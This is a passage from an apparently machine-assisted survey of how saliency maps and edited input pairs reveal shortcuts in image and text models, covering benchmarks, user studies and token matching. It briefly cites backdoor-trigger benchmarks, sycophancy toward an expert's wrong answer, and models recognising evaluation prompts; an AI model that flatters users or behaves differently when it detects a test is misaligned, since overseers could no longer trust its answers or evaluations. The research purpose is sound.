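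They also trained ten scene classifiers for which a dog mattered to different degrees. Every bamboo forest in the training images contained a dog. The first classifier was trained with dogs in no other kind of scene, the second with dogs in one other kind, and so on up to all nine. The more kinds of scene contain dogs, the less a dog helps to identify the scene. All ten classifiers recognised at least 92% of bamboo forests with the dog. Without it, the six classifiers trained with dogs in up to six kinds of scene, including bamboo forests, recognised 75 to 81%, and the other four recognised 93%. The dog's importance therefore drops sharply between six and seven kinds of scene instead of declining evenly.

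### The three measures

All three measures use the object's region score $R_C$, calculated from rescaled maps that keep only positive scores. Yang and Kim included only images the model classified correctly.

The model contrast score compares two models on the same images. It is the object's average region score for the object classifier minus its average region score for the scene classifier. A good method should give a large difference.

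The input dependence rate compares two inputs to the scene classifier. It is the percentage of images for which

$$R_C(x^{+}) < R_C(x)$$

so that the object gets less saliency than the piece of scene it covers. Choosing regions at random gives about 50%.

The input independence rate uses an added object that leaves the model's output almost unchanged. It is the percentage of images for which

$$\frac{|R_C(x^{+}) - R_C(x)|}{R_C(x)} < 0.1$$

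Subtracting either of the two rates from 100% gives a false alarm rate.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best on both input comparisons. On the independence test, most other methods gave the added object much more saliency than the scene behind it in over 80% of images. In Yang and Kim's example, the object stands out in the maps from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

The methods ranked differently on model contrast scores. Grad-CAM again did well, just behind TCAV, a method that tests a model for a concept such as "dog" instead of scoring pixels. But plain gradients did poorly, worse than SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguished between the ten dog classifiers, and the dog's edges stayed visible in all its maps.

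### A dog with almost no effect on the output

An ordinary pasted dog would change the output somewhat, so Yang and Kim used optimisation to make one that didn't. Let $f(x)$ be the list of the model's logits for all classes and $\delta$ the change to the image. Starting from a picture of a dog, they used gradient descent to minimise

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \; - \; \eta\,\|\delta\|_2 \; + \; \mathcal{R}$$

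The first term keeps the logits close to their original values. The second rewards a large change to the image, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to add nothing. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the dog's region. The pixels were also kept close to their starting values, so the result still looks like a dog.

In the example shown, the logits moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with a length of 31.9 for the original list of logits. A distance of 0.2 could change a probability of 0.50 by at most about 0.07. This is a small effect, though a better comparison than 31.9 would be how far an ordinary dog moves the logits. The classifier in this test was trained on scenes without pasted objects, so its training did not particularly favor using dogs.

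### Are these really false alarms?

The optimisation adjusts the pixels until their effects on the output cancel, without making the model ignore the dog. Keeping only positive scores hides this cancellation.

A linear model with two pixels shows the problem. Adding the patch changes both pixels from 0 to 1. In the first row of the table, their weights are 3 and −3, so the score doesn't change. In the second row, both weights are 3, so the score rises by 6. The last three columns give the change in total saliency over the patch.

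| Weights | Output change | Plain gradient, positive scores | Gradient times input, positive scores | Gradient times input, signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 | +6 | +6 |

Gradient times input fails the independence test in the first row only because the −3 was dropped. With the signs kept, it is correct in both rows. The plain gradient passes in the first row, but a linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so it also shows no change in the second row, where the patch accounts for the whole increase.

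Deep networks aren't linear, so adding a dog changes their gradients. But an unresponsive method still has an advantage on the independence test, and even pure noise would pass it. Suppose each pixel gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the dog covers 75 by 75 pixels. The average of those 5,625 scores is close to 0.5 and typically differs by about 1% between two maps, far below the 10% threshold. Noise would score nearly 100% on the independence test, about 50% on the dependence test and about zero on model contrast.

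Plain gradients scored above 50% on the dependence test, so their maps aren't just noise. But their low model contrast score suggests that they passed the independence test partly because they respond weakly to everything. This explanation doesn't fit Grad-CAM, which did well on all three measures.

The other methods' high false alarm rate is still a fair warning about how people use saliency maps. Heat maps often show only positive or absolute scores, and a viewer who sees a bright dog will probably think it affected the prediction. For Integrated Gradients, adding up the signed scores over the whole image would show that the output had barely changed. The benchmark therefore tests maps as people usually display them more than it tests the signed scores behind them.

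All of BAM's models are ResNet-50s from 2019, and its images are ordinary photos with large objects pasted into them. Yang and Kim claim only that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, not that a method that does well on BAM will be right about real images.

### The same watermark in three models

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a newer test, closer to a search for shortcuts. They used 9,600 photos of cats and dogs, and added a translucent watermark to some of them in a fixed position. One group of models learned from photos where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the second group's photos, half of each class had it, and in the third group's, none did. They trained 25 models per group, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUC on three kinds of test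 set.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each class | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Models in the top row had learned the shortcut, because they did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

The researchers then computed maps of the same test photos with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, two forms of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random references) and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). They divided the average absolute saliency in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it for all three groups of models. In one example, subtracting one map from the other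 left almost only the watermark, whether or not the model had learned to use it.

They also measured how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67%, depending on the method. When they compared only the models trained with watermarks mostly on dogs and those trained with watermarks on half of each class, the difference in training explained 2 to 3%. For most methods, the two groups' ratios were also hard to tell apart on a plot, which is useful to know because a share of variation doesn't measure the size of an effect.

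Saliency over the watermark roughly doubled both in models that used it as a shortcut and in models for which it was not a useful shortcut. This is a serious problem for a researcher trying to interpret a difference map.

The models trained without watermarks had the highest ratios, but I don't think all of this saliency is false. Half the photos have watermarks in both the "mostly on dogs" and "on half of each class" test sets, so if the watermark only hid parts of the animals, these models should do about equally well on both. Their AUC was 0.847 on the "mostly on dogs" set and 0.871 on the other, which suggests that an unfamiliar watermark lowered the models' scores for dog. A faithful map would then give the watermark some saliency.

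The models trained with watermarks on half of each class are a better control, because their AUC was almost the same on all three test sets. But they may still use the watermarked pixels. Clark and colleagues point out that a good model might detect the watermark to subtract its effect from the fur underneath. The watermark's positive and negative contributions would then largely cancel, as in the optimised dog, and taking absolute values would hide this. Comparing the signed total over the watermark with the change in output could have distinguished this explanation from a failure of the maps.

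In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The photos looked the same and the classifiers worked about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, adding the watermark lowered the saliency of the watermarked area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the models trained with watermarks. The scores from these three methods depend on the pixel values themselves, so a bright watermark counts for less when bright pixels are close to zero. Deconvolution and the other form of LRP still gave the watermark more saliency, which is consistent with these methods responding to its edges.

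Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two methods that had the fewest false alarms in BAM. They also used only one type of convolutional network and each method's default settings.

### A map that is bright before the edit

False alarms are only half of the question. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook with working code, describes a small test that shows how a difference map can miss a shortcut. (According to the preface, an AI model wrote the book. The test uses one small network, and the book doesn't give the number of test images, so the percentages are only a rough guide.)

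The network had to tell cats from cars in photos of 32 by 32 pixels. One version learned from ordinary photos. The other learned from photos in which every car photo had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. This second version was right 98.0% of the time when the test photos of cars had the square, but only 63.0% of the time when they didn't. The version trained on ordinary photos was right 83.5% of the time with the square and 86.5% without it.

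Birchfield then counted how often a saliency map's highest point fell inside the marker's square, which covers about 2.4% of the image.

| Network | Test photos | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photos | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The result in the last row can be correct even though these photos have no marker. If all cars in training have a white corner and no cats do, an ordinary corner is evidence for a cat. The network has to check the corner in every photo, so a faithful map can be bright there with or without the marker.

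When the corner is already salient without the marker, subtracting the maps can hide the marker's effect. Suppose the corner's saliency is 0.9 without the marker and 1.0 with it. The difference is only 0.1, although the marker may have changed the prediction. If the software also divides each map by its own maximum, a corner that is the brightest point in both maps scores 1 both times, and the difference is zero. If Birchfield used the same photos with and without markers, Grad-CAM's highest point was in the corner both times for at least 92% of them. For plain gradients, the share was between 52 and 56%.

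Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy of the two methods because it can reveal the shortcut even without the marker. This helps when reading a single map but is a disadvantage when subtracting two, because a map that already highlights the corner can't change much when the marker is added.

The marker wasn't hard to detect in other ways. The 35-point gap in accuracy reveals it without any map. Comparing the two networks on marked photos also reveals it, because Grad-CAM's peak falls in the corner 0% of the time for one network and 100% for the other. Yang and Kim's model contrast score is based on the same kind of comparison.

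Misses of this sort are most likely when a shortcut has a fixed position, because a single spot in a clean photo can then show that the marker is missing. Pacemakers usually sit below one of the collarbones, so if a classifier relies on them, that area may already have high saliency in patients without one. A researcher should therefore look at both maps as well as their difference, and treat high saliency in the same place in both as a possible sign of reliance.

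### Does the ranking of methods hold?

In several other benchmarks, experimenters add a trigger, a small patch or pattern, to some training images and give those images a wrong label. The trained model then predicts that label whenever the trigger appears, so a saliency map for that label should highlight the trigger. These benchmarks mostly score a single map of an image with the trigger, so they measure whether a method finds the trigger but not whether its map changes correctly when the trigger is added.

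Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 models. They drew a box around the brightest part of each map and measured its overlap with the trigger. The overlap is the shared area divided by the total area of the two boxes together, so a perfect match scores 1. These are the results for six of their seven methods on a ResNet-50 with a square trigger in one corner:

| Method | 20 by 20 pixels | 40 by 40 | 60 by 60 |
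|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, ranked first for the two smaller triggers and tied for last for the largest. Grad-CAM went from last for the smallest trigger to first for the largest. On another network, VGG-16, Grad-CAM never scored above 0.42.

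Grad-CAM found the right place for the smallest trigger but marked too large an area, so its overlap score was only 0.16. A 50-by-50-pixel box containing the whole trigger would get exactly that score. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pixels inside the detected box with those of the original photo, the model returned to the correct label every time. Plain gradients had a higher overlap score of 0.26, but the same replacement restored the correct label for only 56% of images.

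*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compares 16 methods with a simple edge detector. The score is the correlation between the map and the trigger's true outline on 100 photos for each of two networks. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but Integrated Gradients did not. Occlusion's success is encouraging because occlusion measures an actual change in the output, but according to the paper it has trouble with very small features, large ones and groups of features.

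*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses edited pairs directly. The researchers replaced the pixels that the map scored highest in a marked image with pixels from the clean copy, then checked whether the model stopped giving the wrong label. They compared nine methods on a ResNet-18 and three datasets. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and their relatives generally beat Grad-CAM. This result partly reverses BAM's ranking. Gradient methods did best on small everyday photos, and methods like Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs.

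Taking absolute values consistently improved plain gradients but mattered less for methods like Integrated Gradients, especially on darker images. More visible triggers weren't easier to find, which is some evidence against the idea that these maps respond only to how conspicuous a feature is. This doesn't directly contradict Clark and colleagues, because all the triggers mattered to the model and the test included no equally conspicuous feature that didn't.

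Much of the disagreement about Grad-CAM probably comes from the size of the feature. BAM's objects fill a large part of the image and its measures average over the whole object, so a coarse map is penalised little. Benchmarks that replace individual pixels reward fine detail, which Grad-CAM lacks. For a pacemaker, Grad-CAM would therefore suit the metal case and a finer method would suit the leads, but none of these benchmarks tested medical images. A researcher could add a shortcut of similar size and contrast to a copy of the training data, train one model with it and one without, and check which method's maps distinguish the two models.

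## Can people detect a shortcut from saliency maps?

Benchmarks score saliency maps with a formula, but in practice a person looks at the maps to decide whether to trust the model, and may not know which shortcut to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers and measured whether saliency maps revealed them. They then showed explanations of such models to 200 people.

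### A tag, stripes and blur

Each classifier estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or named the breed of a dog in a photo. The researchers added each shortcut (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared on the hand X-rays in the "pre-puberty" class.

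To find out which models had learned a shortcut, they added it to test images that didn't have it. If $j$ is the class that the shortcut indicates, a model's spurious score is

$$P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ for } x^{+} \;\big|\; \text{it did not predict } j \text{ for } x\big)$$

They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class. So a spurious hand model switched its prediction to "pre-puberty" for more than 85% of the other X-rays when the tag was added.

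This test compares the model's outputs across edited pairs and needs no saliency map. It detected reliance on blur as well as on a tag, which the maps later failed to do.

### Comparing the maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps in four ways. Their ideal map highlights the shortcut and nothing else.

| Measure | This map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | Spurious model, image with shortcut | Ideal map |
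| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious model, image without shortcut | Normal model, same image |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal model, image with shortcut | Spurious model, same image |
| False alarm against the ideal (FAM-GT) | Normal model, image with shortcut | Ideal map |

The known-signal score should be high, because a spurious model's map ought to highlight the tag. The cause-for-concern score applies when a viewer doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. If this score is high, the spurious model's maps look like a normal model's, so the viewer can't detect the shortcut from them. If the false-alarm score is high, a normal model's maps look like evidence of a shortcut.

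All four use the structural similarity index (SSIM). For a small patch of two maps with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches, and identical maps score 1. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

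These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, averaged over five models of each kind:

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

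The maps highlighted the tag in models that relied on it. But they also seemed to highlight it in models that ignored it, where their similarity to the ideal map was above 0.4 for every method on all three tasks. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal score and the most false alarms.

A similarity of 0.4 is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Where both maps are black, only the constants remain in the formula, so the patch scores 1. If both maps are black over 40% of the image, those patches contribute 0.4 to the average, however much the maps differ at the tag.

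It is more informative to subtract the false-alarm score against the ideal from the known-signal score, because dark areas raise both. The difference shows how much closer to the ideal the maps are when the model relies on the tag:

| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
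| Dog photos | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Most of these gaps are small. For dog photos, the plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal when the model did not rely on the tag. A person without a normal model for comparison would have trouble telling whether their model relied on the tag.

Some of the saliency in normal models may be correct. The spurious score counts only predictions that switch to the shortcut's class, and a tag could change a normal model's logits without switching its prediction.

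The cause-for-concern scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.37 is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the spurious and normal models' maps of untagged X-rays differed. But the maps of two normal models trained from different random starting weights may differ just as much, and none of the four measures compares two normal models.

### Why the maps missed the blur

For blur in hand X-rays, the known-signal scores were 0.13 to 0.21, and no method exceeded 0.35 on any task. The maps hardly resembled the ideal even though the models depended heavily on the blur.

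Part of the problem may be that the ideal map for blur covers the whole background, when a model can detect blur without using all of it. Most of the background of a hand X-ray is plain black, and blurring plain black changes nothing, so the evidence is probably concentrated near the hand's outline. A faithful map would then highlight only a small part of the expected area and get a low score. Whether or not the low score is fair, a viewer who saw saliency near the edge of a hand would be unlikely to think of blur.

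### What this means for edited pairs

A researcher with an edited pair already knows which feature was added, so the known-signal and false-alarm results are the relevant ones. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone testing for a visible shortcut to use images that contain it and to compute the map for the class it indicates. An edited pair includes such an image, but the researcher has to guess the class. If a pacemaker makes a model more likely to predict "enlarged heart", a map for "pneumonia" may not show it.

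An appendix to the paper seems to compare a spurious model's maps with and without the tag, which is the comparison behind a difference map, but it doesn't define its labels. For hand X-rays, the similarity was about 0.001 for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, 0.07 for Integrated Gradients and 0.37 for guided backpropagation. If these scores do compare maps with and without the tag, adding the tag greatly changed most of the maps. But the appendix's scores for blur (0.49 to 0.92) don't match those in another table (0.13 to 0.21). It also gives no equivalent scores for normal models, whose maps may have changed just as much.

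### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

In the second part of the study, the participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores from TCAV. To score a concept such as "tag", TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with tags from images without, then measures how moving in that direction affects a class's score. The table shows the median ratings.

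| Explanation | Told nothing: normal model | Told nothing: spurious model | Told of shortcuts: normal model | Told of shortcuts: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group of participants who were unaware of the shortcut conclusively rejected the spurious models. Of the groups that knew about it, only the one shown concept scores rejected them. A concept score gives the feature's name and a number, so the viewer doesn't have to work out what a bright patch on a saliency map means.

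The maps still helped somewhat. People who saw them rated spurious models one point lower than normal ones, with or without the warning, while people who saw only predictions rated spurious models the same or higher. Concept scores also produced a one-point gap, so they differed from saliency maps mainly in producing lower ratings overall. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show much more.

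### Where maps helped

The best-known evidence that people can detect a shortcut from saliency maps is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, described in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They deliberately trained a classifier on photos of wolves with snow in the background and huskies without. Participants trusted the model less after they saw explanations of its predictions. But it was a simple two-class model with an obvious bias, so the result may not apply to harder cases.

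Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used similar photos and a stricter test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They asked people to predict the model's output rather than say whether they trusted the model. Participants studied photos with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for new photos without maps. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous in the photo, regardless of the model.

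| What participants studied | Correct predictions of the wolf and husky model, last session |
|---|---|
| No maps | 62.9% |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 61.4% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Here people learned about a shortcut that nobody had described to them, and the second control shows that a heat map alone doesn't produce the improvement. The shortcut, a whole background of snow or grass, was also easy to see, and participants studied many photos from the same model.

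Saliency maps didn't help with every task. When participants had to predict a classifier's answers on ImageNet photos, half of which it had misclassified, the groups with maps scored between 54.1% and 62.6% in the last session, compared with 58.8% for the group without maps. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the standard faithfulness scores predicted which methods would help people; a faithful map can still be too complicated to use.

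Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found similarly mixed results in a review of 68 user studies. Saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or made it worse. In tasks where people had to judge the AI, the maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong. The choice of saliency method mattered surprisingly little.

### Information that viewers miss

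People may miss a shortcut because the saliency map contains no sign of it, or because the sign is too subtle for them to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives one saliency map and predicts whether the model it came from relies on a shortcut.

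For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The shortcuts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on these unseen models, so a score of 50% means it could not tell the two kinds of model apart.

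The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients on two datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (objects in a room). "Marked class" is the class that had the shortcut in training.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Marked class, shortcut present | Marked class, shortcut absent | Other classes, shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 90% | 84% | 59% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 96% | 90% | 69% |
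| dSprites | Noise | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The last column is the most surprising. The image contains no shortcut and belongs to a class that never had one, yet for 3dshapes the map almost always gave the model away. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign in these maps that a person might use. (They didn't test people.)

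Their result contradicts the earlier study's assumption that people are unlikely to notice a shortcut from saliency maps if a spurious model and a normal model have similar maps of ordinary images. For the square in 3dshapes, the similarity was high (SSIM 0.83), but the second classifier was still right every time. SSIM can miss small but consistent differences.

SSIM can also fail completely. Cardozo and colleagues constructed maps of pure noise that scored above 0.96 for similarity, while the second classifier correctly did no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two unrelated noise images score below 0.001. The scale of the noise may explain the discrepancy. With the usual constants, unrelated noise scores about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 20% of the value range used in the formula, and about 0.8 if it is 1%. Researchers who use SSIM on faint difference maps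 could have the same problem.

The two studies don't conflict on what people can detect, however, because one found that viewers mostly failed to reject spurious models, while the other found that a trained classifier can identify them.

The second classifier also had an advantage that no viewer has in practice. Cardozo and colleagues trained it using 70 models that had the same shortcut it had to detect, so the shortcut was "unknown" only in the sense that it might be missing from the image. They trained a new classifier for each shortcut, so their results don't show that a classifier trained on squares would detect a stripe.

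It is also unclear whether the classifier detected reliance on the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues worked out how it would perform with perfect maps, which highlight the shortcut only when the model uses it. On images of other classes without the shortcut, it would score 49%, because perfect maps look the same for both kinds of model. With the real maps, it scored up to 100%. The real maps must therefore contain some other trace of the model's training, perhaps a difference in texture, and such a trace wouldn't show what the shortcut is.

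### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

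Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

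| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the bias, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but even the top of the interval is well below the full loss.

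One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan article on the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To recognise the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, link it to bone density and then to age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Recognising a pacemaker shortcut would take fewer steps, because the map would highlight the pacemaker itself. The clinicians were also diagnosing patients, whereas a researcher who edits a pacemaker into an X-ray is examining the model.

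A smaller study of brain scans also found little benefit from maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Recent studies, and the missing test

User studies from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated plain gradient maps from three models. They scored whether each map explained the decision and whether it made them trust the model, then picked the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side. Those three maps came from different models given the same image, so participants were not asked to compare an image before and after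 an edit or to find a shortcut.

Trust in a model is a poor measure of whether saliency maps help people detect a shortcut, because a good map should lower trust in a model that relies on one. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which studied other kinds of explanation graphics for biased models, found that people who understood a model better tended to trust it less, largely because they noticed its bias.

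None of these studies tested people on saliency maps from before and after an edit, and how well people can read such pairs appears to be an open question. The closest evidence is an experiment covered by the systematic review, in which 118 non-experts saw either saliency maps (from LIME or LRP) or edited (counterfactual) images. The counterfactual images scored significantly higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

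A proper test would use two kinds of model, one that relies on the added feature and one trained with the feature on half of each class. Some participants would see only how the output changes for each edited pair, and others would also see both maps or the difference map. Everyone would then say whether the model relies on the feature. The main risk is false alarms, because when Clark and colleagues added a watermark to photos, saliency over it roughly doubled in both kinds of model. Participants who answer "yes" whenever the feature lights up would therefore be wrong about most models that don't rely on it. Those who see only the output change might well do better.

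## Does the comparison work for text and language models?

Text models learn shortcuts too. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may rely on an actor's name, and a chatbot may give whichever answer an expert in the prompt recommends. To test for this, a researcher can add the name or the recommendation to a text and compute saliency maps before and after. Subtracting one map from the other is harder than for images, because an inserted sentence shifts all the text after it, whereas a pasted pacemaker only covers existing pixels.

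### Matching the tokens

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a saliency map for text has one score per token. Suppose the original text is "The film was dull", with scores of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9. Inserting "new" before "film" changes the list of scores to 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9, so every original word keeps its score. But subtracting the maps position by position compares the fourth word of the new text, "was", with the fourth word of the old one, "dull", and shows a drop of 0.9. Matching each original word with itself gives a difference of zero for all four.

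Matching tokens between the original and modified inputs is easy because the researcher knows where the new text went. If a word next to the insertion splits into different tokens than before, the researcher can add up its tokens' scores and match whole words.

The inserted text isn't in the original input, so it has no earlier scores to subtract. Its new scores therefore include any saliency the method would give to any sentence in that position.

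Matching also doesn't undo the effect of the move on the model, because the model uses each token's position. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman et al., 2026) reports that the rate at which models adopted an expert's wrong answer changed by up to 9.9 percentage points when only the order of the prompt's parts changed.

Replacing text with other text of the same length avoids most of these problems. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) swaps actors' names in film reviews for random names with the same number of tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes a token's information without shortening the prompt, by letting its position hold any token in the vocabulary.

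Equal length also matters for Integrated Gradients. The reference input for a text is often a row of blank placeholder tokens as long as the text, so a longer edited copy gets a longer reference. The difference map then may not sum to the output change, because the model's output can differ between the two references, as it can with blurred references for images.

### Choosing the output

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and an inserted sentence can shift many of them at once. If a hint raises the logits of answers A and B by 2 each, a map for A alone shows a gain in saliency, although the model's preference between the two hasn't changed. It is better to explain the difference,

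$$S(x) = \text{logit}_A(x) - \text{logit}_B(x),$$

and to use the same A and B for both maps. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) describes this as explaining why a model predicts one token instead of another. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which examines what makes a prompt look like a test to a model, follows the same approach. It applies Integrated Gradients to the logit difference between the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment", and sets the scores of its own instructions to zero so that only the text under study counts.

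### Attention weights add up to 1

Some people use attention weights as a saliency map. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many attention heads. Each head gathers information from the tokens in proportion to weights that it computes with a softmax. If $s_i$ is the head's raw score for token $i$, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Inserting a token adds a term to the sum and, at least in the simplest case, doesn't change the other raw scores. If the new token's weight is $w_{\text{new}}$, each old weight $w_i$ becomes $(1 - w_{\text{new}})\,w_i$. The table shows an example in which the new token has a weight of 0.4.

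| Token | Before | After | Difference | After, as a share of the old tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| dull | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| inserted token | none | 0.40 | +0.40 | left out |

When the new token takes 0.4 of the total weight, every old token seems to lose 40% of its importance. Similar false losses appear when software rescales two image maps separately. Leaving out the new token and dividing the other weights by their sum, 0.6, removes this apparent loss.

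The old tokens do contribute less to this head's output. But the new token may carry nothing relevant to the answer, and later layers can amplify the old tokens' remaining contribution. Attention weights are also an unreliable measure of a token's influence in general. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites earlier work in which they were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

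### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested saliency methods on shortcuts they had planted in text, much as other researchers planted tags and watermarks in images. They used short film reviews, film reviews about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or not. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the data and inserted them in three ways:

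- **Single token:** one of two tokens gives away the label.
- **Token in context:** the token gives away the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order gives away the label.

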